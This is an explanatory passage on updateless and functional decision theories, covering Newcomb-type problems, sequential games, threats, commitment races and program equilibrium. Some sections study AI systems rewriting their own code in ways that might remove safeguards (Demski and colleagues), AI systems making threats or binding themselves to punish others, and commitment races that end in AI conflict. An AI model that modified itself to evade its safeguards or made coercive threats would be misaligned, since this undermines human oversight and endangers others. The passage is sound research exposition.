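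In both versions, she chooses the policy that is best by her original probabilities. She acts on the demonstration in the first version only because Omega's payment depends on how she responds to it.

None of this explains why someone who knows that the coin landed tails should care what would have happened after heads. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) offers a metaphysical reason, tracing the theory to the view that every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe and that a person does not differ in principle from an automaton that functions identically. On that view, the agent gives up $100 in one universe so that her counterpart in another receives $10,000. Dai goes further and suggests that, by default, a general decision theory should allow for the physical existence of every mathematical structure.

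The procedure itself doesn't require such a large universe. Dai uses the original probabilities to help describe the agent's preferences about how all the candidate programs should run. Learning which program contains her doesn't have to change those preferences. But an agent who cares only about the world she is in has different preferences, and Dai's description gives her no reason to adopt the ones it describes.

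### Two copies that must answer differently

In 2010, Dai found a simple problem that the original rule could not reliably solve. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

The copy numbered 1 has to work out what its choosing A would imply about the other copy's choice. If it implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B would imply that the other chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it implies that the other copy chooses B, then choosing B would imply that the other chooses A, and both options look equally good. The first copy might as well choose A, but the second can reason the same way and also choose A, in which case they get nothing.

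Dai's solution was to set the number aside at first and compare complete policies:

| Choice on seeing 1 | Choice on seeing 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and choose the same policy. Each then looks up its own number and takes the action the policy assigns to that number. This version of the theory is called UDT 1.1, and the original is called UDT 1.0.

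Let x be what the agent has observed, O a possible outcome and u(O) its utility, and let P be her original probabilities. An agent who updates by EDT chooses the act a with the highest

Updating: Σ P(O | x, a) × u(O)

Under UDT 1.0 she removes the observation from what she conditions on, and supposes only that a is how she responds to it:

UDT 1.0: Σ P(O | her response to x is a) × u(O)

Under UDT 1.1 she first finds the policy π with the highest

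UDT 1.1: Σ P(O | her policy is π) × u(O)

and then does what π prescribes for x.

A lucky mathematical intuition, such as one that associates 1 with A and 2 with B, could also let the copies succeed under UDT 1.0, but the theory does not specify that association.

Demski and colleagues show that UDT 1.0 can also fail when the two answers should match. An agent chooses a red or a green button, loses her memory of the choice, and chooses again after being told that this is the second time. She gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If she thinks her other choice will be green with probability g, green is worth 10g and red 5(1 − g), so she chooses red when g is below 1/3. As with the woman who put her passport in the worse drawer, each red choice is best given the other. Under UDT 1.1 she compares the two choices as a pair and chooses green both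 times. She would also choose green under UDT 1.0 if she were not told which choice she was making, because one response would then determine both choices.

The repair relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. Dai doubted that reasoning about how agents' choices are linked would lead different agents to a fair outcome, since it had not been enough even for two copies of one agent.

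### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks which output would have the best results, given that everything else that depends on the function would change too. For example, a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that work out the same sum depend on the same function. Even if both are pink, their colours are not linked in this way, because buying a green calculator in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

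Write F(x) for the function's output on the observation x, and "do" for surgery on a node in a diagram. The rules for CDT and FDT then look much alike:

CDT: Σ P(O | x, do(a)) × u(O)

FDT: Σ P(O | do(F(x) = a)) × u(O)

In the first formula, the agent conditions on x, whereas in the second, x only determines which node she sets. When Omega asks her for money after tails, she sets the node for her response to that request, and heads keeps its original probability. An FDT agent therefore pays Omega. FDT agrees with UDT here, although its use of surgery on a diagram comes from TDT.

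That surgery is one reason FDT has a separate name. In a comment on the LessWrong discussion *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, Soares recalled that Dai did not endorse the causal style of reasoning and declined to be a co-author partly for that reason. Dai hoped that agents could condition on logical facts much as they condition on other evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such an evidential version of FDT but point out that nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work when the condition is a false logical statement.

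An agent using the published formula for FDT chooses one response at a time, as in UDT 1.0. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version that compares policies, and that the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. One participant in the discussion considered the published formula a step backward from UDT 1.1. Soares replied that he knew of no case that required comparing policies but didn't involve some kind of coordination between agents, and that not updating accounts for much of what he had once credited to choosing policies.

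Another comment offers a possible counterexample. You wake up in a red or a blue room and press one of two buttons. A predictor works out which button you would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and you get $100 if that button differs from the one you pressed. You are the only person choosing, but you still need to coordinate your responses to the two colours.

Levinstein and Soares later presented FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), with new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

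### Two separate choices

A theory that doesn't update can still be evidential or causal. MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two questions. The first is how the agent works out what follows from an option. She can treat it as evidence, as an intervention on physical causes, or as an intervention on a logical fact about her decision function. The second is whether she chooses an act given what she has observed, or a decision rule without conditioning on any observation. This gives six theories, with the following choices in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy:

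| Theory | Opaque second box | Two full boxes in view | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updating FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

When the agent can see two full boxes, only the second question matters. All three updating theories recommend taking both boxes, and all three updateless theories recommend taking one. When the agent plays against a copy of itself, only the first question matters, because neither player observes anything to update on before choosing. Agents who consider only physical causes defect in this case.

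Updateless CDT shows most clearly that the two questions are separate. Its followers care only about physical effects, yet they take one box because they choose a decision rule, and the predictor's forecast is an effect of that rule. This requires the rule to exist before the forecast, as in the causal version of Meacham's theory.

TDT does not fit neatly into the table. Its followers take one box even when they can see that both are full, as the updateless theories recommend, but they update on the result of Omega's coin toss.

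Dai's own theory is also hard to classify. He meant it to be evidential, but its recommendations seem to differ from those of updateless EDT in the smoking example, where a gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* says that a UDT agent smokes. She chooses as though she were writing her own source code from scratch, so she disregards any influence the gene might have had on it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer to group UDT with FDT.

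MacDermott and colleagues also compare how agents could learn what each theory requires them to know. An agent using updateless EDT only needs to observe how people with different decision rules fare. An agent using updateless CDT could run an experiment that assigns rules to people at random. FDT requires knowing the effects of changing a logical fact, and nobody knows what observation or experiment would reveal them. MacDermott and colleagues suspect that updateless EDT is an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only in problems like the smoking example, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

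Abram Demski gives a reason for that suspicion in *coherent care* (2026). An agent who follows CDT smokes whether or not she has the gene. If she knows this about herself, she can't believe that her smoking is evidence that she has the gene, even though other people's smoking is evidence that they have it.

### No need to bind oneself

A decision theory is reflectively consistent if someone following it would never choose to replace it with another. CDT fails this test, because a follower who expects to meet predictors would want to change her way of deciding before they make their forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would still want to follow CDT in any Newcomb problem where the forecast had already been made. Some causal decision theorists accept this conflict.

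An updateless agent has no such wish. Suppose someone offers, before anything has happened, to bind her to do a if she observes x. She evaluates the commitment using her original probabilities and utilities. If she later observes x without having bound herself, she compares her options using the same probabilities, utilities and consequences, so she does what she would have bound herself to do. In the desert, she would not spend $200 on an enforceable contract, since she is going to pay the motorist anyway. Like a follower of Meacham's theory, she does not need to have made a plan earlier.

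Unlike an EDT agent, an updateless agent would not pay for a blindfold in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she expects to gain $10 by seeing inside the boxes, because she can take the $1,000 on the rare occasions when the second box is empty.

In *coherent care*, Demski rejects the view that UDT and CDT don't really disagree because UDT identifies the best policy and CDT the best act. Demski argues that an agent is a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose, not a series of separate choices. Demski would also judge decision procedures by how well they do on average when placed in the same problem, so that UDT and CDT are compared by the same standard. UDT finds the best procedure for any problem in which the agent's beliefs are suitably accurate, but it needs her original probabilities to do so, while CDT and EDT need only her current state of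 mind.

### Can an agent trust its later choices?

The argument that an updateless agent does not need to bind herself assumes that nobody rewards the binding itself. If the motorist rescued only people who had signed contracts, regardless of what they would have done without one, the agent would have to sign. Demski and colleagues make this assumption precise and examine when a UDT agent would want to change its own decision rule. They study this partly because an AI system that could rewrite its own code might remove its safeguards.

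Their example of such an alteration is a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron. For any policy that involves rewiring, there is another with the same outward behaviour, in which the robot only pretends to solder and then acts as the rewired robot would have. Under the policy fairness assumption, both policies have the same expected utility.

For UDT 1.1, the first theorem follows because the agent compares all policies, and every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that does not. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation beforehand, so it never has to trust a later decision. Real agents can't work out a response to every situation in advance. A better result would show that an agent can trust its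 later choices without knowing what they will be.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, since the agent works out each response when it needs it. But the agent can fall into traps like the one with the coloured buttons, which would give it a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. The second theorem rules out these traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's responses to be at least as good as its own response. With policy fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it more or less amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

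The third theorem replaces these assumptions with five others:

1. A self-modifying act changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot trigger further modifications.
2. Such an act is worth the same as pretending to do it, on the supposition that the agent would have given the new response anyway.
3. The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later response belongs to the best pair of responses" as from the best pair itself.
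4. It is certain that the later response it would choose on its own is the one that belongs to the best pair.
5. It is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, although it need not know what it will choose.

The proof compares self-modification with acting now and choosing again later. By the second assumption, self-modification is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary act now and a fixed response later. By the third, the agent can expect at least that much without knowing which later response belongs to the combination. The fourth and fifth assumptions imply that the agent will give that response without being forced to, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

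This agent reasons about its own later choices without knowing them in advance, but the assumptions are demanding. Demski and colleagues compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They consider the limits on self-modification severe, and they note that the proof requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which is hard to do without contradiction. They also want a theory for agents that have not had time to work out everything their beliefs imply, but they offer only conjectures about it.

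According to Demski's *understanding trust project update* (2026), a follow-up paper drops the sharp distinction between ordinary and self-modifying acts and allows that any act might, with some probability, disrupt the agent's computation. Demski has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a newer project on when one reasoner should trust another if both update.

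## How do timeless and updateless agents play sequential games?

Timeless and updateless agents can reach outcomes that backward induction rules out, such as passing to the end of the centipede game, but only when the other player is a copy of them or can predict what they would do. Cases are harder when both players can predict each other and each wants the other to adapt.

### Copies in the centipede game

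Suppose two exact copies of an updateless agent are about to play the four-node centipede game, and a coin toss will decide which is Ann and which is Bob. Each cares only about her own payoff. Because both will follow the same policy, and each is equally likely to get either role, each copy's expected payoff from a policy is the average of Ann's and Bob's payoffs at the outcome it leads to.

| Where the policy ends the game | Ann | Bob | Value before the toss |
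|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Node 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Node 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Node 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Never stops | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The best policy is never to stop, so the copies pass at every node. At node 4, the copy playing as Bob gives up 1 by passing, because she was equally likely to become Ann, who gains 3 from the same policy. The same reasoning leads an updateless agent to pay Omega after tails, and someone who would keep the $100 can reject the reasoning here too.

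The coin toss would not be enough for two strangers, because if one always passes, the other does best to stop at node 4 whenever she is Bob, which gets her 6 in either role. Copies can't take advantage of each other in this way, because both would do it. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* identifies a class of games in which an agent can use UDT without assuming that the others do. If all players assign the same value to each outcome, everyone using UDT is a Nash equilibrium that gives them the highest possible expected payoff. The absent-minded driver's problem belongs to this class, but the prisoner's dilemma and a centipede game between selfish strangers don't.

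An agent who is unsure whether she faces a copy can weigh the possibilities. Suppose the other player is a copy with probability s and otherwise stops at every opportunity. Always passing then has an expected payoff of 5.5s + 1 × (1 − s), and stopping at once gives 1.5, so she passes if s is above 1/9. Suppose instead that the other player always passes if not a copy. Passing could then mean missing a chance to exploit the other player, so she passes at node 4 only if s is above 1/3.

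Now suppose the copies have always known their roles. Bob no longer has any reason to care about what Ann gets, but Ann has the same code as he does and can work out what he would do. If she predicts his policy and responds in the way that is best for her, his options are:

| Bob's policy | Ann's best response | Payoffs (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at node 2 | Stop at node 1 | 2, 1 |
| Pass at node 2, stop at node 4 | Stop at node 3 | 4, 3 |
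| Always pass | Always pass | 6, 5 |

So Bob always passes, for the same reason that the hitchhiker pays. He would gain 1 by stopping at node 4, but if he were going to stop there, Ann would not have let him reach it. A follower of TDT passes too, since Ann's forecast depends on the output of his computation. Even if a coin toss assigned the roles, this is his only reason to pass at node 4, because he conditions on the result of the toss.

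The table assumes that Ann adapts to Bob. If Bob predicts Ann and adapts to her instead, and neither can randomise, her best policy is still to pass at both her nodes. Bob then stops at node 4, so she gets 3 and he gets 6. Whichever player adapts, both do better than if the game stopped at node 1, but each would rather be the one who adapts.

### The prisoner's dilemma in turns

In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, Ann chooses first and Bob sees her choice before making his own. Bob still gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever Ann did, so under backward induction he defects. Ann foresees this and defects too, so each gets 1.

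If Ann can predict Bob's policy, his best policy is to copy her move. She then gets 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates, and Bob also gets 5. If he promised to cooperate whatever she did, she would defect and he would get 0.

Her forecast doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose she is right with probability q, and cooperates only if she expects him to copy her. Then

- copying is worth 5q + (1 − q);
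- always defecting is worth q + 6(1 − q).

Copying is better if q is above 5/9. An updateless Bob therefore returns Ann's cooperation if she is even moderately good at reading him, although he could safely defect once she has cooperated.

In 2009, Dai raised a worry about this game when the two players reason in similar ways but are not exact copies. An ordinary Bayesian would say that once Bob has seen Ann's move, his own choice tells him nothing more about hers. An updateless Bob doesn't condition on the move he has seen, so he still treats their choices as correlated. But if he has much more computing power than Ann, he can work out her move by simulating her reasoning. He is then no longer uncertain about what her computation returns, so the correlation disappears and he defects. If Ann can foresee this, she defects too.

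UDT as Dai formulated it doesn't prevent this. If the agent's "mathematical intuition subroutine" is designed to be as accurate as possible, it will run the simulation. Bob might do better with a less thorough subroutine, but he can't choose one under the theory. Another participant in the discussion asked why Bob would provoke mutual defection, since Ann's move could depend on his and he could reason about her program without running it. Dai answered that Bob had no choice. He could keep simulating Ann until she ran out of time and had to act.

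Yudkowsky posed a related challenge in which humanity plays exactly 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a paperclip-maximizing machine, with payoffs in human lives for humanity and in paperclips for the machine. Backward induction from round 100 leads both sides to defect in every round. With Ann and Bob's payoffs, each would finish with 100 instead of the 500 they would get by cooperating throughout.

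Many readers replied that cooperation makes sense early on because the opponent might not be fully rational, much as in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. Yudkowsky was asking about the case where neither side thinks the other might be stupid. He said he would cooperate if he expected the machine to take one box in a Newcomb problem with him as the predictor, and that this reasoning applied equally to every round. If the machine did not behave as he expected, he might switch to tit for tat.

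This makes cooperation in round 100 no harder to justify than in round 1. But the justification depends on what kind of opponent the machine is. Against a fixed tit-for-tat program, a timeless agent cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects, finishing with 501, because none of the program's moves depend on what the agent would do in the last round. As one reader objected, two minds with different goals need not reason alike, so humanity could not assume that the machine's choice depended on humanity's.

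### Refusing a bad offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split $10 with a responder in whole dollars. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she refuses, both get nothing. By backward induction, she accepts any positive offer, so the proposer need not offer more than $1.

A responder who would refuse anything below $5 does better if the proposer can predict her, because his best offer is then $5. But if he can't predict her, or has a different idea of what is fair, she ends up refusing money. In a work of fiction, Yudkowsky described a compromise in which the responder accepts low offers just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If she considers an even split fair and is offered x dollars, where x is below 5, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/(10 − x).

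| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts slightly less often than | Responder's average, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

The proposer averages slightly less than $5 from every one of these offers, so he can't gain by making them. The responder gets something from proposers who make them anyway, while a responder who always refused them would get nothing. She accepts with the same probability whatever the reason for the low offer, so the proposer doesn't gain by binding himself to offer $4.

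The rule doesn't supply the standard of fairness it needs. Suppose the proposer sincerely believes that he deserves $6. He offers $4, and about one time in six both players get nothing. They lose much less than they would if each insisted on their own standard, but the loss continues in repeated games unless one of them changes their mind.

### Threats

Soares and Fallenstein describe a threat against a wealthy AI system that trades stocks. A researcher who has its source code can release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the system sends him $100 million within a day. He is cautious and releases the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, a system that follows CDT pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless system would refuse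 to pay, so he doesn't release the virus against it.

The case for refusing weakens if some people carry out threats regardless of how the victim would respond. Suppose a fraction t of such researchers would release the virus anyway, and the rest would do so only if they expected payment. A system that pays always loses 100 million. One that refuses loses 150 million with probability t, so refusing is better only if t is below 2/3. An updateless agent decides using her original probabilities. If they put t below 2/3, she refuses even when she can see that this researcher was not bluffing.

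In a second version, the researcher already has the system's original code, and the system gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides. A CDT system won't rewrite itself to refuse, because the researcher will base his forecast on the original code, which the system can no longer affect. An updateless version of CDT fails here too. A UDT system treats the researcher's analysis of the code and its own decision as results of the same computation, so it refuses.

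Updateless agents can also make threats, including the kind that subgame-perfect equilibrium was meant to exclude. Under backward induction, Selten's chain store never fights. If competitors could predict its policy, an updateless chain would adopt a policy of fighting every entrant, because they would then all stay out. But a competitor can be updateless too. If the chain can predict that he will enter regardless of its policy, its best policy is to accommodate him.

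| In one town | Chain | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor adapts to a chain that would fight: he stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Chain adapts to a competitor who will enter: it accommodates him | 2 | 2 |
| Neither adapts: price war | 0 | 0 |

In an ordinary game tree, the competitor moves first and the chain second, and backward induction uses that order to select the middle row. When each player chooses a whole policy in advance, the order of moves no longer determines which player must adapt to the other.

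### Who goes first?

Dai found an example in which a player does better if the others adapt to it, and the best way to become that player is to follow CDT. Omega has built two AI systems that follow TDT and have different goals, and it asks you to design a third. The first two systems see your design's source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with Ann and Bob's payoffs, and neither player knows who its opponent is.

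If you submit a CDT system, each TDT system has an even chance of facing the other one. Cooperating is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, and defecting is worth 1, because the other TDT system would also defect. So both cooperate, while your system defects and gets 6. If you submit a TDT system, all three cooperate and yours gets 5. You should therefore submit the CDT system even if you follow TDT yourself. If you were playing in person and could rewrite your own mind, you would want to stop following TDT.

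Yudkowsky replied under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that TDT was meant for problems where the payoff depends on the agent's decision, not on the algorithm that produces it. In this game, the other systems respond to how your system's choice depends on theirs. He also asked what would happen if the two TDT systems decided to defect whenever someone submitted a CDT system. Submitting one would then earn you 1 instead of 6, so you would submit a TDT system instead. You were counting on the TDT systems to adapt to your choice, but they could equally expect you to adapt to theirs. Yudkowsky said that who acts first in such a negotiation is an open problem.

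A larger version of the example became a standard objection. It has 99 agents who follow logical decision theories (the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT) and one who follows CDT. Everyone plays everyone else once without knowing who is who. With the same payoffs, the CDT agent gets 99 × 6 = 594, while each of the others gets 98 × 5 = 490. The 99 logical agents keep cooperating because they would get only 99 each if they all defected.

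Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, answers with a story about a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, Omega bombed an orphanage if the logical agent's algorithm outputs picking up the bill. A CDT agent can take the money without causing harm, but that doesn't make the logical agent wrong to leave it. Similarly, if a logical agent defected in the tournament, the 98 others would defect too, whereas the CDT agent's defection doesn't affect what they do. This explains why a logical agent shouldn't imitate the CDT agent, but being the only CDT agent in the tournament is still an advantage, which is all that Dai's designer needs.

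Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that advantage. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a human and a UDT agent each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human accurately, and the human knows this. The human names 9, and the agent predicts this and names 1, its best response. The agent gets only $1 because the human could rely on it to predict the 9.

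Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem with the same difficulty, known as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor has limited computing power and forecasts the agent's choice by general reasoning about her. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor step by step:

1. She runs the simulation and learns what the predictor put in the opaque box.
2. She now regards the contents as a known fact that doesn't depend on her decision, so she takes both boxes.
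3. The predictor can work out that an agent like her would do this, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

An agent too weak to run the simulation would have taken one box and received a million. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes this as a problem in which more computing power appears to hurt. It also mentions Slepnev's formal model, in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger mathematical axioms, so each can in a sense know what the other will do.

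The obvious fix is for the agent to ignore the simulation's result, or not to run the simulation. LessWrong readers suggested that she might prove that relying on any very long proof would leave her with only $1,000, and so rely on a shorter one. But the formal versions of UDT they were discussing gave her no way to act on such a discovery. An updateless agent sets aside what she has observed, but in these versions she still uses everything she has calculated.

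*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* connects this to how players settle on one equilibrium when a game has several. Many explanations assume that players have met before and learned what to expect. UDT agents choose a policy without such experience, which makes it harder for them to know which equilibrium they are in, or to predict and trust each other.

### Commitment races

If the player who adapts gets the smaller share, both players have reason to commit before they learn what the other has done. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls this a commitment race. A familiar example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, provided the other notices in time to swerve.

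Committing "first" here can mean committing before discovering the other agent's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time. Two agents who have never met may each be working out what the other is like. Becoming updateless means making many commitments at once, so an agent may feel pressure to do it early, before she has thought carefully about what those commitments should be. Others may also be able to examine her reasoning, in which case she can't bluff.

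Kokotajlo compares the race to commit first to the centipede game. The agents would do better as a group if they all waited until they knew more about the world and each other, but each gains by committing slightly before the others. In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Each counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what its chosen solution to bargaining problems allows, but the two have chosen different solutions. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up in all-out war.

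He answers the objection that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment by arguing that the pressure to hurry makes agents commit before they are wise enough to see the danger. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replies that an AI system could bind itself by changing its code, and could prove more easily than a person that it had done so. He presents the problem tentatively and says it might turn out not to be serious.

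One possible way to make the race less attractive is to adapt the rule for low offers in the ultimatum game. Suppose each driver in a game of chicken gets −100 if neither swerves and 0 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be fair, and worth 2 to each driver on average. If one driver throws out the steering wheel instead, a driver following the adapted rule swerves with a probability of 97%. The committed driver then gets 0.97 × 5 + 0.03 × (−100) = 1.85 on average, which is less than the 2 from the coin toss.

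An agent who always responds this way removes the incentive to commit first against her, and she responds the same way regardless of when the commitment was made. If someone commits anyway, she gets −3.97 on average instead of the −1 she would get by always swerving. Kokotajlo's two AI systems would usually reach an agreement if they both used such a rule, despite their different ideas of fairness, but each would have to adopt it before adopting something worse.

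### Programs that read each other's code

A more exact way to study players who can predict each other is to let them choose computer programs to play for them. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which Ann and Bob each submit a program that receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game between the people who submit the programs.

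The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Ann and Bob both submit it, they get 5 each. If Bob switches to anything else, Ann's program defects, and he gets at most 1. So neither has any reason to switch, even under standard decision theory.

In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld explains to Filan that this equilibrium is fragile. An extra space in one program, or the same conditions written in a different order, would make both defect. People who write their programs independently are unlikely to produce the same text.

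Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solved this with programs that reason about what the opponent does instead of how its code looks. A basic program of this kind searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the proved statement would be true. The logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, so a proof that both cooperate does exist. Their code doesn't have to match, and neither program cooperates with an opponent that defects.

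Oesterheld's own proposal is a program that cooperates with a probability of 1% and otherwise simulates how the opponent's program would play against it, then copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and this continues until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a further simulation. That has a 1% chance of happening at each level, so the chain is about 100 levels long on average. All the other programs in the chain then copy the last one and cooperate. If Bob submits a program that always defects, Ann's program cooperates only 1% of the time, so he gets 1.05 on average instead of 5.

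These programs avoid the trap that Dai described for the stronger player. Oesterheld's program simulates its opponent but then copies the opponent's move instead of choosing the most profitable response. Because it copies, it also cooperates with a machine that cooperates unconditionally, whereas a follower of TDT would defect and gain 1.

Conitzer and Oesterheld note that program equilibrium leaves aside how an agent should reason for itself, because it requires rationality only of the designers. Program equilibrium also doesn't settle who has to adapt. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. In Slepnev's number game, the players could submit programs that name 9 and 1 respectively if they recognise each other and 10 otherwise, and neither player could gain by switching. Programs that divide the money equally would be just as stable. Oesterheld tells Filan that researchers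 have no agreed formal definition of the robustness they want, partly because it is unclear how harshly a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates slightly less than it should.

### Perfect prediction

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, keep the game tree and change what the players assume about the past. Each player believes that the others foresaw her move and would have foreseen any other move she might have made. They therefore look for an outcome that everyone could know in advance and still have reason to bring about. Starting from the first node, they apply two principles:

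1. Discard an outcome if the player at the current node, on foreseeing it, could choose another branch in which every remaining outcome is better for her.
2. If every remaining outcome in one branch is better for that player than everything left in the others, she takes that branch, and the reasoning moves on to the next node.

In the four-node centipede game, Ann would get 1 if Bob stopped at node 2. If she foresaw this, she would stop at node 1 and get 2, so the players discard the outcome where Bob stops at node 2. Every other outcome after a pass gives her at least 3, so she passes. Bob then passes too, because stopping at node 2 is no longer possible. At node 3, Ann would rather stop and get 4 than pass and get 3 when Bob stops at node 4, so the players also discard the outcome where Bob stops at node 4. If Ann passes at node 3, the only remaining outcome is the end of the game, so both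 players pass, and Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 5.

Fourny and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game of perfect information has exactly one such equilibrium if there are no chance moves and neither player is indifferent between two outcomes. No other outcome is better for both players. Their proof doesn't rely on what anyone would do at a node that play doesn't reach, so it avoids the backward induction paradox. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the idea to games in which players can't see every earlier move, but some games with simultaneous moves have no equilibrium of this kind.

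Perfect prediction and updatelessness give the same result in the centipede game, but they can give different results in other games. Under the two principles, players who take turns in a prisoner's dilemma first discard the outcome in which Ann cooperates and Bob defects, because Ann would get 0 and could get at least 1 by defecting. Ann is now certain to get 5 if she cooperates, so they also discard mutual defection, which would give her 1. That leaves mutual cooperation and the outcome in which Ann defects and Bob cooperates. Ann prefers the second because it gives her 6, so she defects, Bob cooperates in reply, and he gets 0.

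Bob would have got 1 under backward induction. Fourny and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium is not always an improvement for both players, and here only Bob does worse. He cooperates because he believes that if he were going to defect, Ann would have foreseen it and cooperated. An updateless Bob whom Ann could predict would also take her forecast into account, but he would compare complete policies. A policy of copying Ann's move gives her a reason to cooperate, and Bob gets 5. The two principles do not allow for that policy, because they apply to one outcome at a time and don't cover how Bob would have responded to a different move.

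## Is it a mistake to follow the best policy when doing so is known to cost you?

An updateless agent who sees $1,000 in one open box and $1 million in another takes only the million, although she knows she could take the $1,000 too and lose nothing. She defends this by saying that people with her policy usually find the million there, while people who would take both boxes usually don't. Her critics agree that this explains why she is rich but deny that it makes her choice a good one.

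### Better choices or better offers?

The argument that one-boxers end up richer is called "Why ain'cha rich?", and Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a version of it in arguing for FDT. Defenders of CDT reply that the one-boxers had better offers. Schwarz points out in *Why ain'cha rich?* that a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have had nothing by taking only one. He imagines a dinner where guests known to endorse CDT order from a five-star menu and guests known to endorse EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this isn't evidence that they choose better.

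This reply assumes that the one-boxer and the two-boxer faced different choices, which is part of what the two sides dispute. To compare people's records, one has to decide which of them faced the same choice. Schwarz discusses three ways of doing so, which favour different people:

| Two people face the same choice if they share | Richer group, second box opaque | Richer group, both boxes in view |
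|---|---|---|
| The rules of the game | One-boxers | One-boxers |
| What they know when they choose | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Everything outside their control | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |

Defenders of FDT need the first standard, defenders of EDT the second and defenders of CDT the third. Schwarz prefers the third but admits that he can't justify it to someone who doesn't already accept it. He thinks his opponents are in the same position, and that arguments of this kind therefore always beg the question. Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, also concludes that the argument doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

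Defenders of EDT can't simply appeal to long-run winnings either. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. Whatever she tells you, the Red Sox bet looks better by $1, so under EDT you always make it and lose an average of 70 cents, whereas under CDT you bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents. An updateless agent also bets on the Yankees, because it compares the bets using the odds from before the announcement.

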